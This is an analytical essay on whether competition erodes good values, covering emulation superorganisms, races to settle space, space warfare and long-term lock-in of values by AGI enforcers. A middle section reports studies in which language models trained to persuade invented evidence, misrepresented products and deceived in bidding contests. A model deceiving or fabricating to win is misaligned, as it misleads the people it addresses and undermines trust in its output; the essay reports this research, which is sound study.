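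Competition between countries could spread superorganisms even where people disliked them. A government could ban them, but if the economy doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon be able to dominate the rest. Shulman also gives a military example in which two powers can each destroy the other completely by striking first, but the retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals but close to routine for a superorganism, which could replace its lost members as soon as it had built new computers. Superorganisms might therefore start wars that nobody else would risk.

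Shulman expects these groups to make a singleton easier to create. One trusted mind, copied billions of times and regularly reset, could staff an army, a police force and a civil service without its values changing. There could be as many of these officials as other residents. Two countries that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams made up of copies loyal to each side, then restore the copies to their saved state so that they took no secrets home. These methods could enforce a liberal constitution, a treaty against dangerous experiments, or what Shulman calls an appalling and permanent totalitarianism. He says the prospect raises the risk of a singleton with bad values and lowers the risk of unrestrained competition.

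In his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson attributes to Shulman's employer at the time the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world, and he treats Shulman's paper as extra support for it. Shulman's own position is a bit weaker. He says only that emulations would plausibly try to form a singleton if they could solve their coordination problems, and he worries that selection would already have changed their values by the time they succeeded. Superorganisms near subsistence would face great pressure to adopt changes that raised output, even at some risk of insanity or altered values.

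He advises choosing and testing the earliest emulations with great care, and encouraging benevolent characters among them. If the original thousand people matter as much as Hanson's scenario suggests, this is the right place to intervene. Doing so would set the character of the first generation, which later generations could keep or change.

### What rich societies show

The world today gives some reason to doubt that selection has much power over values. Assadi observes that many practices that seem to hold countries back are very common. For example, many governments restrict civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and pollution from fossil fuels costs money in lost work and medical care. Some constitutions and many features of the world religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

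This evidence is weaker than it looks, because practices that slow growth would still be common today even if selection were slowly eliminating them. At one doubling every 15 years, an economy grows about a hundredfold in a century. On the growth-penalty formula, a practice with w = 10 per cent would fall from 50 to 39 per cent of the world's resources over that time, and one with w = 1 per cent would fall only to 49 per cent. A historian would struggle to notice either change amid wars, migrations and fashions.

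Competition may also never eliminate some of these practices. A country that pays more for electricity is a little poorer, but it doesn't necessarily grow more slowly year after year. If the extra cost lowers its income by a fixed 2 per cent, its share of the world economy drops once and then stays level. Its share would keep falling only if the cost also slowed its growth.

A trait can spread even when the people who have it have fewer children, if children don't get it mainly from their parents. Bostrom cites Kirk (2001), which found that university-educated women had 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. If education passed strictly from mother to daughter, two groups of equal size would reach a ratio of about 99 to 1 in favour of the less-schooled after ten generations. Yet universities have expanded enormously, because people get their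 education mainly from schools, which the daughters of less-schooled women can attend. Teaching can likewise preserve values that would otherwise disappear because the people who hold them have fewer children.

Fast technological change also interrupts selection. A practice that suits one level of technology needs time to spread, and recently the technology has changed before the practice could take over. Assadi illustrates this with the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a fair complaint only if the next war is very different. This also counts against the five-and-a-half-year figure for emulations, which assumes that the same way of life keeps its advantage through 66 doublings. The past century contained fewer than seven, and few people would say that the institutions that worked best in 1926 still work best today. If technology changed as quickly per doubling in an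 emulation economy, the advantage might pass back and forth between good values and their competitors many times before good values fell to 1 per cent.

Assadi gives two reasons why this protection may not last. Technology may one day stop improving, which would give selection enough time to take effect. People also may not stay rich. Hanson calls the present the "dream time", a short period in which wealth has grown faster than population and people are rich enough to act on beliefs that don't help them survive. If a given stock of resources can yield only a limited amount of wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population can then grow until most people are poor again. Assadi thinks the modern age may be a gap between two long eras of subsistence, one before the industrial revolution and one after growth reaches its limits.

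The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, since no economy can keep doubling forever. The second half assumes that population will grow when it can, but in many rich countries today, couples have fewer children than they could afford. A defender of the dream-time view has to argue that groups who want large families will eventually outnumber everyone else, and that their children will want large families too. The example of education is a reason to doubt that the children will, since schooling can change what they want. This doubt mostly disappears with emulations, because a copy doesn't go through schooling that could change its views on how many copies to make.

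### Language models trained to win

Experiments with AI systems now test more directly what competition rewards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience, then checked whether the models had become less honest.

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling a product, writing a statement for an election candidate, and posting about a news story on social media. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote competing messages. Another model played twenty readers with different personal backgrounds, who picked the message they preferred, and the writer was trained on the winner. In a second version, called text feedback, the writer also learned to predict what the readers had thought. GPT-4o then judged the results on 1,024 new items for each task. The models had instructions to stay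 truthful throughout.

These are the results for the text-feedback version. An untrained model would win 50 per cent of contests against itself.

| Job and model | Wins against the untrained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
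| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist language in the election statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. Across both models, nine of the ten measures got worse. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell while the posts won more often. The gains in persuasion extended from simulated readers to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

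Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by about 40 per cent, but only from roughly 9 to 13 out of 1,024, and it hardly won any more sales. The results also changed when El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and education instead of by personal biography. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. So competition for an audience can reward dishonesty, but how much depends on the audience.

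Wei, Desai and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026). They had models play the prosecutor in 1,221 historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. The model got a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Because the list was fixed, another model could check fairly reliably whether the prosecutor had invented anything. The only substantial reward was the change in the juror's belief.

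When the juror started out 10 per cent convinced, 100 steps of training raised the average shift in the juror's belief (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims in two settings they had not been trained on, a house sale and nutrition advice.

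Wei and colleagues found that logical argument, like fabrication and pressure on the juror, was associated with larger shifts in belief. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training strengthened whichever ones the model happened to find. When the researchers subtracted points for each dishonest or coercive tactic, the models used 55 to 57 per cent fewer of them, and up to 72 per cent fewer if they had first been trained on clean examples from a stronger model. They also became less persuasive than they could have been. Without the penalty, the effect of the clean examples wore off as training continued. This very slightly supports Bostrom's preference for changing incentives over trying to start with the right kind of agent.

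Other results are less clear. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of similar training produced no statistically clear change in behaviour. Fifty steps may have been too few, but the result is a reason not to assume that any competitive reward automatically produces dishonesty.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) come closest to the language of natural selection in *Evolving Deception*. They had six leading models of late 2025 compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios, then had each model reflect on the outcome and rewrite its own instructions. GPT-5, given no guidance about honesty, won 48 per cent of its bids after the rewrite, up from 6 per cent, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent. The other five models changed in the same direction.

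But the models were already very dishonest at the start, with at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, and each revised its instructions only once. The comparison with honest strategies is also doubtful. Two of the models that received guidance towards honesty made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four for those without guidance. They also talked more, so a smaller share of the conversation was deceptive. Since they weren't honest bidders, the experiment doesn't show how well real honesty would have done.

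None of these experiments is a case of values evolving. In most of them, a trainer chose the reward, compared the outputs and adjusted the model. In the study by Ying and colleagues, the models rewrote their own instructions, but as part of a procedure the researchers had designed. The models didn't gain resources by winning, use them to make copies of themselves, or lose their place to a rival that won more. In El and Zou's setup, the messages varied and survived, and the model was more like their environment. The trainer could also reverse the change by altering the reward, as Wei and colleagues partly did, but nobody could do that in an evolutionary future.

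It is also unclear whether the models' values changed or only their behaviour. When Wei and colleagues asked the trained prosecutors whether claims they had invented were true, the models had become worse at telling. Some of the fabrication was therefore closer to confusion than to a willingness to lie. But teaching a model to recognise fabrications almost perfectly barely reduced its use of dishonest tactics, so confusion wasn't the whole explanation.

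Training could plausibly turn into evolution, and Dan Hendrycks argued in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that competition between companies would cause this. Firms would keep whichever model earned the most, train its successor on its output, and spend the profits on running more copies. Values, or at least dispositions, would then vary between models, pass to their successors, and spread at different rates. Other forces would also act on that market. American law already forbids deceptive sales practices, and OpenAI's system refused when El and Zou tried to train one of its models on election material, though it had no comparable rule for sales or social media. Real customers can also check a claim elsewhere and stop buying from a seller who invents things, which El and Zou's simulated readers could not do.

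## Whether a race to settle space would waste most of it

An economy that doubled every month would soon use everything one star could supply, and could then grow only by using other stars. Writers on the far future call this unclaimed matter and energy the *cosmic commons*. A race for it could harm good values in two ways. Groups that value only growth might take most of it before anyone else arrived, or the racers might use up so much on the way that little remained for any purpose, whoever won.

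### Hanson's model of the frontier

The fear of a wasteful race to settle space comes largely from a model that Hanson built in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens.

Hanson pictures space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A colony grows at an oasis and then launches seeds, craft that can each found a new colony. He assumes that whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because he doubts anyone could enforce a claim to an empty one against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists decide how long to grow before launching, how far and how fast to send their seeds, and how much *hardness* to give them, meaning the ability to survive dust and radiation. Faster and harder seeds require more resources, so a colony can launch fewer of them.

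The number of living seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next region is:

G = R(s) ÷ (C × A)

R(s) is what the colony has to spend after growing for s years, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. If seeds fly x light years at speed v, a generation takes T = s + x/v years, counting the time a seed needs to stop as part of s. Lineages at the frontier end up solving this problem:

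make x/T as large as possible, subject to G ≥ 1

Lineages at the frontier advance as fast as they can without dying out. An example with invented numbers shows why. Two lineages both send seeds ten light years at half the speed of light, and one seed in 100 survives. Each colony of the slower lineage grows for 100 years and then launches 1,000 seeds, which found ten new colonies. Each colony of the faster lineage launches only 100 seeds after 60 years, which found just one. The slower lineage has far more descendants, but it takes 120 years to cover each ten light years, while the faster one takes 80. After 2,400 years, the slower lineage is 200 light years from home, and the faster one is alone at the frontier, 300 light years out.

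Any lineage still multiplying at the frontier could give up some of those extra colonies for speed, and a rival that did so would outrun it. This competition lowers G until it reaches 1, when on average one seed from each colony survives to found another.

Hardness is very valuable in this race. If the danger per light year is constant and one plain seed in a trillion survives a crossing, doubling the seeds' hardness raises that to one in a million. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each harder seed.

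Far from home, Hanson expects the frontier to settle into a wave that moves at a steady speed w:

1/w = 1/v + m/g

Here m is the rate at which seeds die per light year at the end of a flight, and g is the growth rate of a colony's resources when it launches. The first term is the flying time for each light year, and the second is the growing time that makes up for lost seeds. If seeds fly at half the speed of light, 1 per cent die per light year, and resources grow by 2 per cent a year, the wave moves at 0.4 times the speed of light. If resources grow by only 0.1 per cent a year, it moves at about 0.08 times the speed of light.

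Like any selection, all of this requires values that vary and are inherited. It also requires colonies to act without central control for many generations. Hanson also finds that colonists selected in this way wouldn't leave an oasis until growth there had begun to slow. If the first settlers behaved similarly, people wouldn't leave the solar system in large numbers while its economy was still speeding up, which would give them some time to agree on rules.

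### What the frontier leaves behind

The wave equation also implies a minimum growth rate. If the wave moves at 0.4 times the speed of light and seeds die at the same rate as before, a colony growing by less than about 0.67 per cent a year can't keep up, even if its seeds fly at almost the speed of light. Colonists would therefore use whatever they could quickly turn into seeds and ignore the rest. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. They would leave some oases untouched. Colonists who fell behind would hurry after the frontier instead of staying to build anything lasting.

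This fits the astronomical puzzle quite well. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars in which surrounding matter blocked less than 1 per cent of each star's light. It is also less bleak for good values than his title suggests, because a star gives off its light over billions of years and patient latecomers could use what remained. Hanson accepts that slower waves of settlers with different preferences might follow, though he doesn't model them. A wave from the same origin at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume the first wave did in the same time.

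Ten years later, Hanson's chapter about life a million years from now, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, paid more attention to settlers who stop chasing the frontier. A lineage can leave a tiny part of its resources at oases it has passed and still stay competitive for a long time, because selection works only weakly against this. If a few settlers stayed at even a few rare oases, their descendants would soon develop most of the other oases nearby, and the region behind the frontier would be full of life.

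Those settlers' values would depend partly on chance. Hanson assumes that a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, so the first settlers keep what they have. The population long after the wave has passed then depends on which frontier lineages happened to leave settlers behind, and how early. Those settlers could include people with good values, but their ancestors would have had to keep up with the frontier, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years.

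The chapter also gives a reason to act early. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, richer and better-equipped ships can overrun anyone who leaves against the rules. Once that growth slows and enough fast colonists are far enough away, threats and rewards from the centre no longer work. Only the rules for the frontier have to be in place by then, not a complete set of values. Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants at that time.

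### Shulman's reply

In 2012 Carl Shulman argued on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that good values would hardly be at a disadvantage in such a race. He imagines two civilisations that start near each other, at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand. His argument is a form of strategy-stealing, in which the Eudaimonians can expand just as the Locusts do until they reach the farthest accessible galaxies, and only then start creating good lives.

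The Eudaimonians' probes have to carry an extra instruction to change what they do later. But any self-copying probe already needs an AI system, star maps and a library of technical knowledge, so the instruction might add only a billionth to the data. The data are a small part of a craft that also carries engines, fuel and factories. Shulman suggests that the extra load might slow travel by a trillionth. At that rate, after ten billion light years the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts and would arrive less than four days later. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would affect arrival times far more.

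Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are moving away too fast for anyone to catch. Only those within about 15 billion light years are potentially reachable, so the race would end before a difference of a trillionth could matter. In an endless universe full of reachable resources, even that difference would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything beyond them.

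The instruction also has to survive all that copying, but Shulman, like Bostrom, expects error correction to make meaningful mutation very rare. Shulman says the instruction could be to obey orders sent later, behind the frontier, so it needn't define a good life. That would leave more time to choose values, though anyone who could forge those orders would gain control of everything the probes had settled.

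The Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed at first, whenever this increased the total they could eventually turn into good lives. Shulman gives extravagant examples, such as dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that help the frontier move a trillionth faster for a while. As the reachable universe fills up, they can gain less from extra speed, and they would have no reason to burn the last places they reached.

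Hanson replied in a comment on the post that this could work for people who controlled a large part of the early frontier and were patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else until competing no longer helped. He added that this "does require a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. He is right about the probe, but humans still have to agree to build it that way.

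Another reader pressed this point, arguing that nobody would profit personally from good lives in a distant galaxy and that probes that only copied themselves would be easier to build. Shulman replied that the first launches would need a huge joint effort, and that people wouldn't find Locust probes a very exciting cause. A probe with a purpose could offer its backers protection, knowledge and, within our own galaxy, slow shipments of matter home. The same reader worried that mutation might still produce a faster-growing lineage, and that settlers might have to spend everything on defence. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help defenders. Constant danger might prevent plans that took trillions of years, but settlers could still use their resources quickly. The reader concluded that he had probably been somewhat too pessimistic.

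### How much speed is worth buying

Shulman explains how the Eudaimonians could keep their share, but he doesn't estimate how much both civilisations would burn before they stopped. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, comes closer to an estimate. He considers civilisations that can turn matter completely into energy. If one of them makes a fraction f of its launch budget into probes and uses the rest to power them, their speed is:

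v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. The table applies this to a trip of 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the galaxy.

| Budget made into probes | Budget used as energy | Speed, as a fraction of light's | Arrival after a light signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.866 | 15,500 years |
| 27% | 73% | 0.963 | 3,900 years |
| 10% | 90% | 0.995 | 500 years |
| 1% | 99% | 0.99995 | 5 years |

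Sandberg gets the 27 per cent figure for a civilisation that wants its probes to reach every part of a huge sphere at the same time, with the farthest ones flying at nearly the speed of light. Each further tenfold increase in the resources used per probe saves less time than the one before.

These percentages apply only to the launch budget, which can be tiny compared with the resources the probes will reach. By Sandberg's figures, one solar system has enough mass and energy to send more than five million kilograms of probes to each of about 10^22 targets across the reachable universe.

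Dust and radiation also limit how fast anyone can usefully go. At 94 per cent of the speed of light, thin interstellar gas delivers about 150 kilowatts to each square metre of a probe. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent, though a long, thin probe could go faster. Sandberg also considers a speed so high that even the faint background radiation of space would produce particles on impact. To launch at that speed, a civilisation would have to harvest a region 464 times as wide as it would for 87 per cent of the speed of light, or a hundred million times the volume. If the slower launch used a whole solar system, the faster one would use a hundred million, which is still only a hundred-trillionth of his 10^22 targets.

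Sandberg doesn't think that using resources to go faster would waste a significant part of space. But he finds that a race could end very unequally. If two groups start from the same place with the same technology and no secrets, the one with more resources can send faster probes to every target its rival chooses. In principle, a group with 51 per cent of the resources could win everything. A slight difference in starting resources could therefore decide whether people with good values get all of space or none of it.

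A poorer group can sometimes win by collecting more resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years. A poorer rival would take about 360 years if it went straight there, but it can arrive in 214 by first settling nearby stars and pooling their resources. The richer group could have done the same, so it loses only if it makes a mistake.

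Once everyone can fly at the highest safe speed, using more energy no longer gets a probe there earlier. Racers might then send huge numbers of probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one would happen to arrive first. Sandberg accepts that this could use up any amount of resources. He also warns that distant groups can't enforce agreements on each other, and that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. Computers can do more with the same energy in colder surroundings, and the universe will be much colder in the far future. On this view, even a race that used little fuel could lead to a huge loss if conflict stopped people from waiting.

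### A commons or a fixed prize?

Wei Dai and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about something close to Sandberg's lottery tickets in 2026, in the discussion of Dai's button game. Greenblatt had said that the competition is for a nearly fixed prize. Dai replied that space looked to him more like a tragedy of the commons, in which each party gains by taking more and all of them end up poorer. Greenblatt thought that a civilisation can send a vast number of probes at almost the highest possible speed with a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more wouldn't help, though he said he hadn't looked into it seriously.

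Dai first argued from relativity that overtaking a rival near the speed of light takes ever more energy. When another participant answered that each extra decimal place of speed gains very little, he conceded that his argument wasn't conclusive and turned to the number of ships. In his model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Player A burns an amount a, player B burns b, and A ends up with:

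(0.5 − a) + a ÷ (a + b)

The first part is what A has left, and the second is A's share of the new galaxy. When both players burn 0.25, half of what each began with, neither can gain by changing plans. They then split the new galaxy equally and have 0.75 each, when they could have had 1 each by agreeing to burn almost nothing.

In the model, the amount wasted depends on the size of the prize and the number of players. If the two players competed for 1,000 galaxies at once, each would burn everything it owned, but this would waste only about 0.1 per cent of the total. If ten equal players competed for one galaxy, they would together burn 90 per cent of a galaxy trying to win it. If players fought over every new galaxy this way, the losses could be enormous.

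The important assumption is that burning twice as much keeps increasing a player's share. This would be reasonable if more ships meant better odds of capturing a system, but wrong if the first small probe could secure it for good.

A participant who had spent some time on the question the year before had initially thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy, but had since lowered that probability to about 30 per cent. The participant pointed out that Hanson never estimates what fraction the race would burn, and that his results are compatible with less than a millionth. A race powered by starlight would burn less than that, since in the 100,000 years light takes to cross the galaxy, the Sun gives off only about seven billionths of the energy in its mass. Dai suggested that settlers might use small black holes to turn a star's mass into energy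 much faster. If they could, the slow rate at which stars release energy would no longer keep most of the fuel from being burned. The participant still thought extreme waste was plausible and that nobody yet had a strong argument either way, which seems about right.

### Attack and defence

Large fleets are worth building only if they can take or destroy what someone else holds. Beren Millidge, who notes that he isn't a physicist, considers whether they could in a November 2025 essay, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. He imagines a universe that is already full, where people with well-behaved AI systems might share space with hostile aliens or rogue AIs in other galaxies, and asks how worried those people should be.

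He considers lasers, very fast projectiles and invasion fleets. A laser beam arrives without warning but can't change direction. If the target is 2.5 million light years away, the attacker sees it as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes just as long to get there, so the attacker has to predict the target's movement over five million years. Defenders could spread out into billions of small habitats on random orbits. A projectile can correct its course but can only destroy things. An invasion fleet could capture the habitats, but it has to slow down on arrival. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes, Millidge explains that the ships must carry fuel for braking and more fuel to accelerate that fuel.

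An unsigned critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, makes nine objections to Millidge's physics. Some seem right, such as that black holes make poor shields because they focus light, and that magnetic sails could slow ships without fuel. The critique also objects that Millidge's laser beams would spread as they travel, producing a spot with a radius of 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the laser. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a laser 1,000 kilometres wide would make a spot about 29 million kilometres in radius, far more than the few hundred kilometres that the critique attributes to Millidge. But by the same formula, a 300-kilometre spot would need a laser about 100 million kilometres wide, and the critique says it would need one at least a thousand times that width. A physicist should check both essays carefully.

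The critique still concludes that defence probably has the advantage. Its most useful objection is that Millidge assumes two equally powerful sides, but in a world of value erosion the fastest-growing group might be much larger than its neighbours. *Colder War* disputes that defence has the advantage, arguing that a solar system's defenders wouldn't see ships coming at a large fraction of the speed of light until it was too late.

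In a comment below Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, put the chance that defence has the advantage at "perhaps like 80%". He concluded that letting growth-only agents compete freely might lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. The 80 per cent is a personal estimate, for which he gave no calculation. The 20 per cent follows if such agents destroy all of that value when attack is easier and none when defence is easier. If they also destroyed 10 per cent of it when defence is easier, the expected loss would be 28 per cent. Greenblatt thinks people would need serious safeguards if defence turned out to be weak, and while they were still unsure.

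An advantage for defenders helps whoever arrives first, including groups with terrible values. Wiblin, in *War in space*, thinks that whether defenders have this advantage might even affect decisions humanity makes fairly soon, because if they do, early settlement could matter for billions of years. Commenters on Carlsmith's talk worried that a race to launch would favour people who don't stop to reflect, and that nobody could later fight a just war against a well-defended society that was causing immense suffering. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, it is worth waiting a year to travel about a billionth faster. A group that waits while its technology improves may therefore lose nothing, but it can't catch up with rivals that have already left at the highest possible speed.

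### The physics that would decide it

How much more fuel a probe needs to go slightly faster depends heavily on how it brakes. With a perfect engine that turns all its fuel into light, Sandberg finds that a probe must leave with 3.7 times the mass of its payload to stop from 87 per cent of the speed of light, and 5.8 times to stop from 94 per cent. With his figure for a fusion engine, the same formula gives about 64,000 times and 2.7 million times. The extra speed would therefore make each fusion probe about 42 times as heavy, compared with 1.6 times for the perfect engine. If probes had to brake with fusion engines, a race for speed could be very wasteful after all. Magnetic sails, which push against the thin gas between stars, could avoid the need for most of that fuel.

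How much selection can change settlers depends on how many stops they make. Crossing the galaxy in hops of ten light years takes about 10,000 generations, but Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong have outlined a way to send probes from one solar system directly to every reachable galaxy. Probes travelling at half the speed of light would still get 86 per cent farther if they stopped every billion years to accelerate again. Sandberg thinks stops about 330 million light years apart might be reasonable, which would mean fewer than 50 on the way to the edge of the reachable universe. Suppose one settler in a million belongs to a faster-spreading type that gains 10 per cent on the others in each generation. After 50 generations, the type would still be only about one settler in 10,000, but after 145 it would be half the population. A short chain of stops would therefore limit gradual change, but it wouldn't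 restrain a group that cared only about growth from the beginning.

Defending a system against attack may take very little energy. The critique of Millidge estimates that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light would take about 10^20 joules. The Sun gives off that much in less than a microsecond, and launching the projectile takes about a million times as much energy. Warning time is a bigger problem. Light from a projectile one light hour away takes an hour to reach the defenders, who then have less than seven minutes before the projectile arrives. They would need sensors and weapons far out from what they wanted to protect.

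Even a perfect shield against projectiles might not protect a star system. Some physicists think that empty space could collapse into a lower-energy state. This process, called vacuum decay, would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Greenblatt gives roughly a 40 per cent chance that someone could trigger it deliberately, based on the views of the best-informed people he has heard from. If that is possible, one reckless group with few resources could destroy even star systems that are too well defended to capture.

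## Whether preventing erosion requires fixing values, and whether a fix would last

If one reckless group could make empty space collapse, everyone else would need a ban on it that held everywhere, but they wouldn't need to agree on much else. People who disagreed completely about religion, art and the good life could all support the ban, and their descendants could keep changing their minds about everything it didn't cover.

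The same may be true of value erosion. If the argument's first four premises are correct, people have good reason to limit competition, but they could do that without choosing final values for everyone.

### Four arrangements

Four possible arrangements differ in what they fix and in which kind of erosion they stop.

| Arrangement | What it fixes | Does it stop replacement by rivals? | Does it stop change from within? |
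|---|---|---|---|
| One set of final values | What everyone with power aims at | Yes, if it lasts | Yes, if it lasts |
| A standing rule against growth-only agents or unlimited copying | A short list of forbidden agents and acts | Only by the rivals on the list | Mostly no |
| Agreed ownership of space | Who holds which star systems | Yes, if owners can keep what they hold | No, but it removes one cause |
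| A delay while people reflect | Nothing after the delay ends | For a while | Only if the delay covers the competition that causes it |

A standing rule would deal with the most frightening rivals and leave nearly all other values alone. But small differences in growth also add up, so a rule that banned only the fastest growth would slow the competition without ending it. The rule would probably also need to be combined with something like Bostrom's taxes and subsidies.

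Agreed ownership of space would remove much of the reason to race. MacAskill considers several ways to divide it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Whoever arrives first could keep a star system, governments could auction systems, or negotiators could agree on some principle of fairness. If defence is much easier than attack, the first division might last indefinitely, apart from gifts and trades. Secure owners wouldn't have to grow to survive, so they could live by their own values, but those values could be terrible.

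A delay protects only against what it stops. If governments banned settlement outside the solar system but let emulations compete freely on Earth, selection could still change the values of the people who were supposed to use the delay to reflect.

### What enforcement would take

Defenders of early lock-in can reply that these milder arrangements need an enforcer almost as powerful as a singleton. An illegal emulation that doubled its numbers every month would have a billion copies after two and a half years, so inspectors would need access to nearly every computer able to run one. A treaty on space settlement may be even harder to enforce. MacAskill thinks that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Anyone who could harvest most of that output could break the treaty within hours, and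 the ships might be impossible to catch.

Assadi discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing a climate treaty should deposit large sums in advance and lose the money if they cheat. This could work well for emissions, but ordinary penalties look weak when cheating could win a galaxy, which is worth more than any deposit.

MacAskill suggests a stronger method that still doesn't require a world government or one country ruling another. Two countries could build all their military and police machines to obey a treaty, and check that each other's machines really would. This depends on people learning to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings much better than they can now.

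It's unclear whether such a treaty would count as a singleton. Assadi thinks the boundary is fuzzy, and isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789). That example should worry anyone who hopes to keep an enforcer's role limited, because the loose confederation soon gave way to a much stronger union. MacAskill also warns that a world that at first agreed on only a few minimal norms might end up locking in much more.

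So the reply is largely right about power, but it doesn't show that people have to fix their final values. A very strong enforcer could have a very short list of rules. Keeping the list short is the difficult part, because an ambitious government may add to it if amendments are allowed. Banning amendments would make any mistake in the list permanent.

Agreed ownership might need a strong enforcer for the shortest time, because owners could defend their systems themselves once they had settled them, if defence really was easy.

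### How a fix could last

Any of these rules would have to outlast the people who wrote it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that this is possible. They say a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if there was real uncertainty beforehand about its long-run outcome and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Society could still change a great deal after such a lock-in. MacAskill adds that it is also lock-in when a ruler could give up power but never will.

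In MacAskill's summary of their method, a dominant power writes a constitution and builds an artificial general intelligence whose goal is to enforce it. The power lets this system run the country, or replaces all soldiers and police with machines that obey it. The power also stores copies of the system in many places. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution, whereas people today have to rely on the Supreme Court's interpretation.

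Storage is probably the easiest part. If there are ten copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and the surviving sites replace lost copies, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10^20. In practice, the risks might not be independent, because one software flaw or successful coup could affect every site. The original copy would also have no information about the ten thousand years since its creation. Someone would have to explain the new world to it before it could judge anything, and that person could mislead it.

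Rulers who don't age would also make values last longer. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design their successors and citizens to share their values. Shocks might be rarer too, since a civilisation that had already made most possible inventions would face few surprises from new technology, and better forecasting would help it avoid mistakes.

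A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of collapse falls. A regime with a constant one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, but only about one in 22,000 of lasting ten million. With MacAskill's doubling, 27 periods would cover more than a billion years. If the regime has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, it has about a 25 per cent chance of surviving them all. If its risk of collapse starts at 5 per cent and halves every period, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. The case for near-permanence therefore requires the risk of collapse to keep falling for as long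 as the regime lasts, and no historical regime provides much evidence about whether it would.

The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* describes lock-in as one of the weakest points in its writer's case that this century could settle the very long-run future. He calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

### Selection inside the regime

An evolutionary psychologist raised a more basic objection in an online discussion, *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*. As long as a regime's subjects reproduce with variation, any trait that helps them evade or resist the regime should spread. The ruling family would change too, because its children would inherit a random mixture of their parents' traits. Within a few generations, the dynasty might be nothing like its founder.

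He thinks replacing the family with a machine doesn't solve the problem. If the machine's values and methods are fixed, its subjects will eventually find a weakness, as gazelles would if cheetahs stopped evolving. If it can adapt quickly enough to keep up with them, its values will change too, so its rule won't be permanent in the sense that matters.

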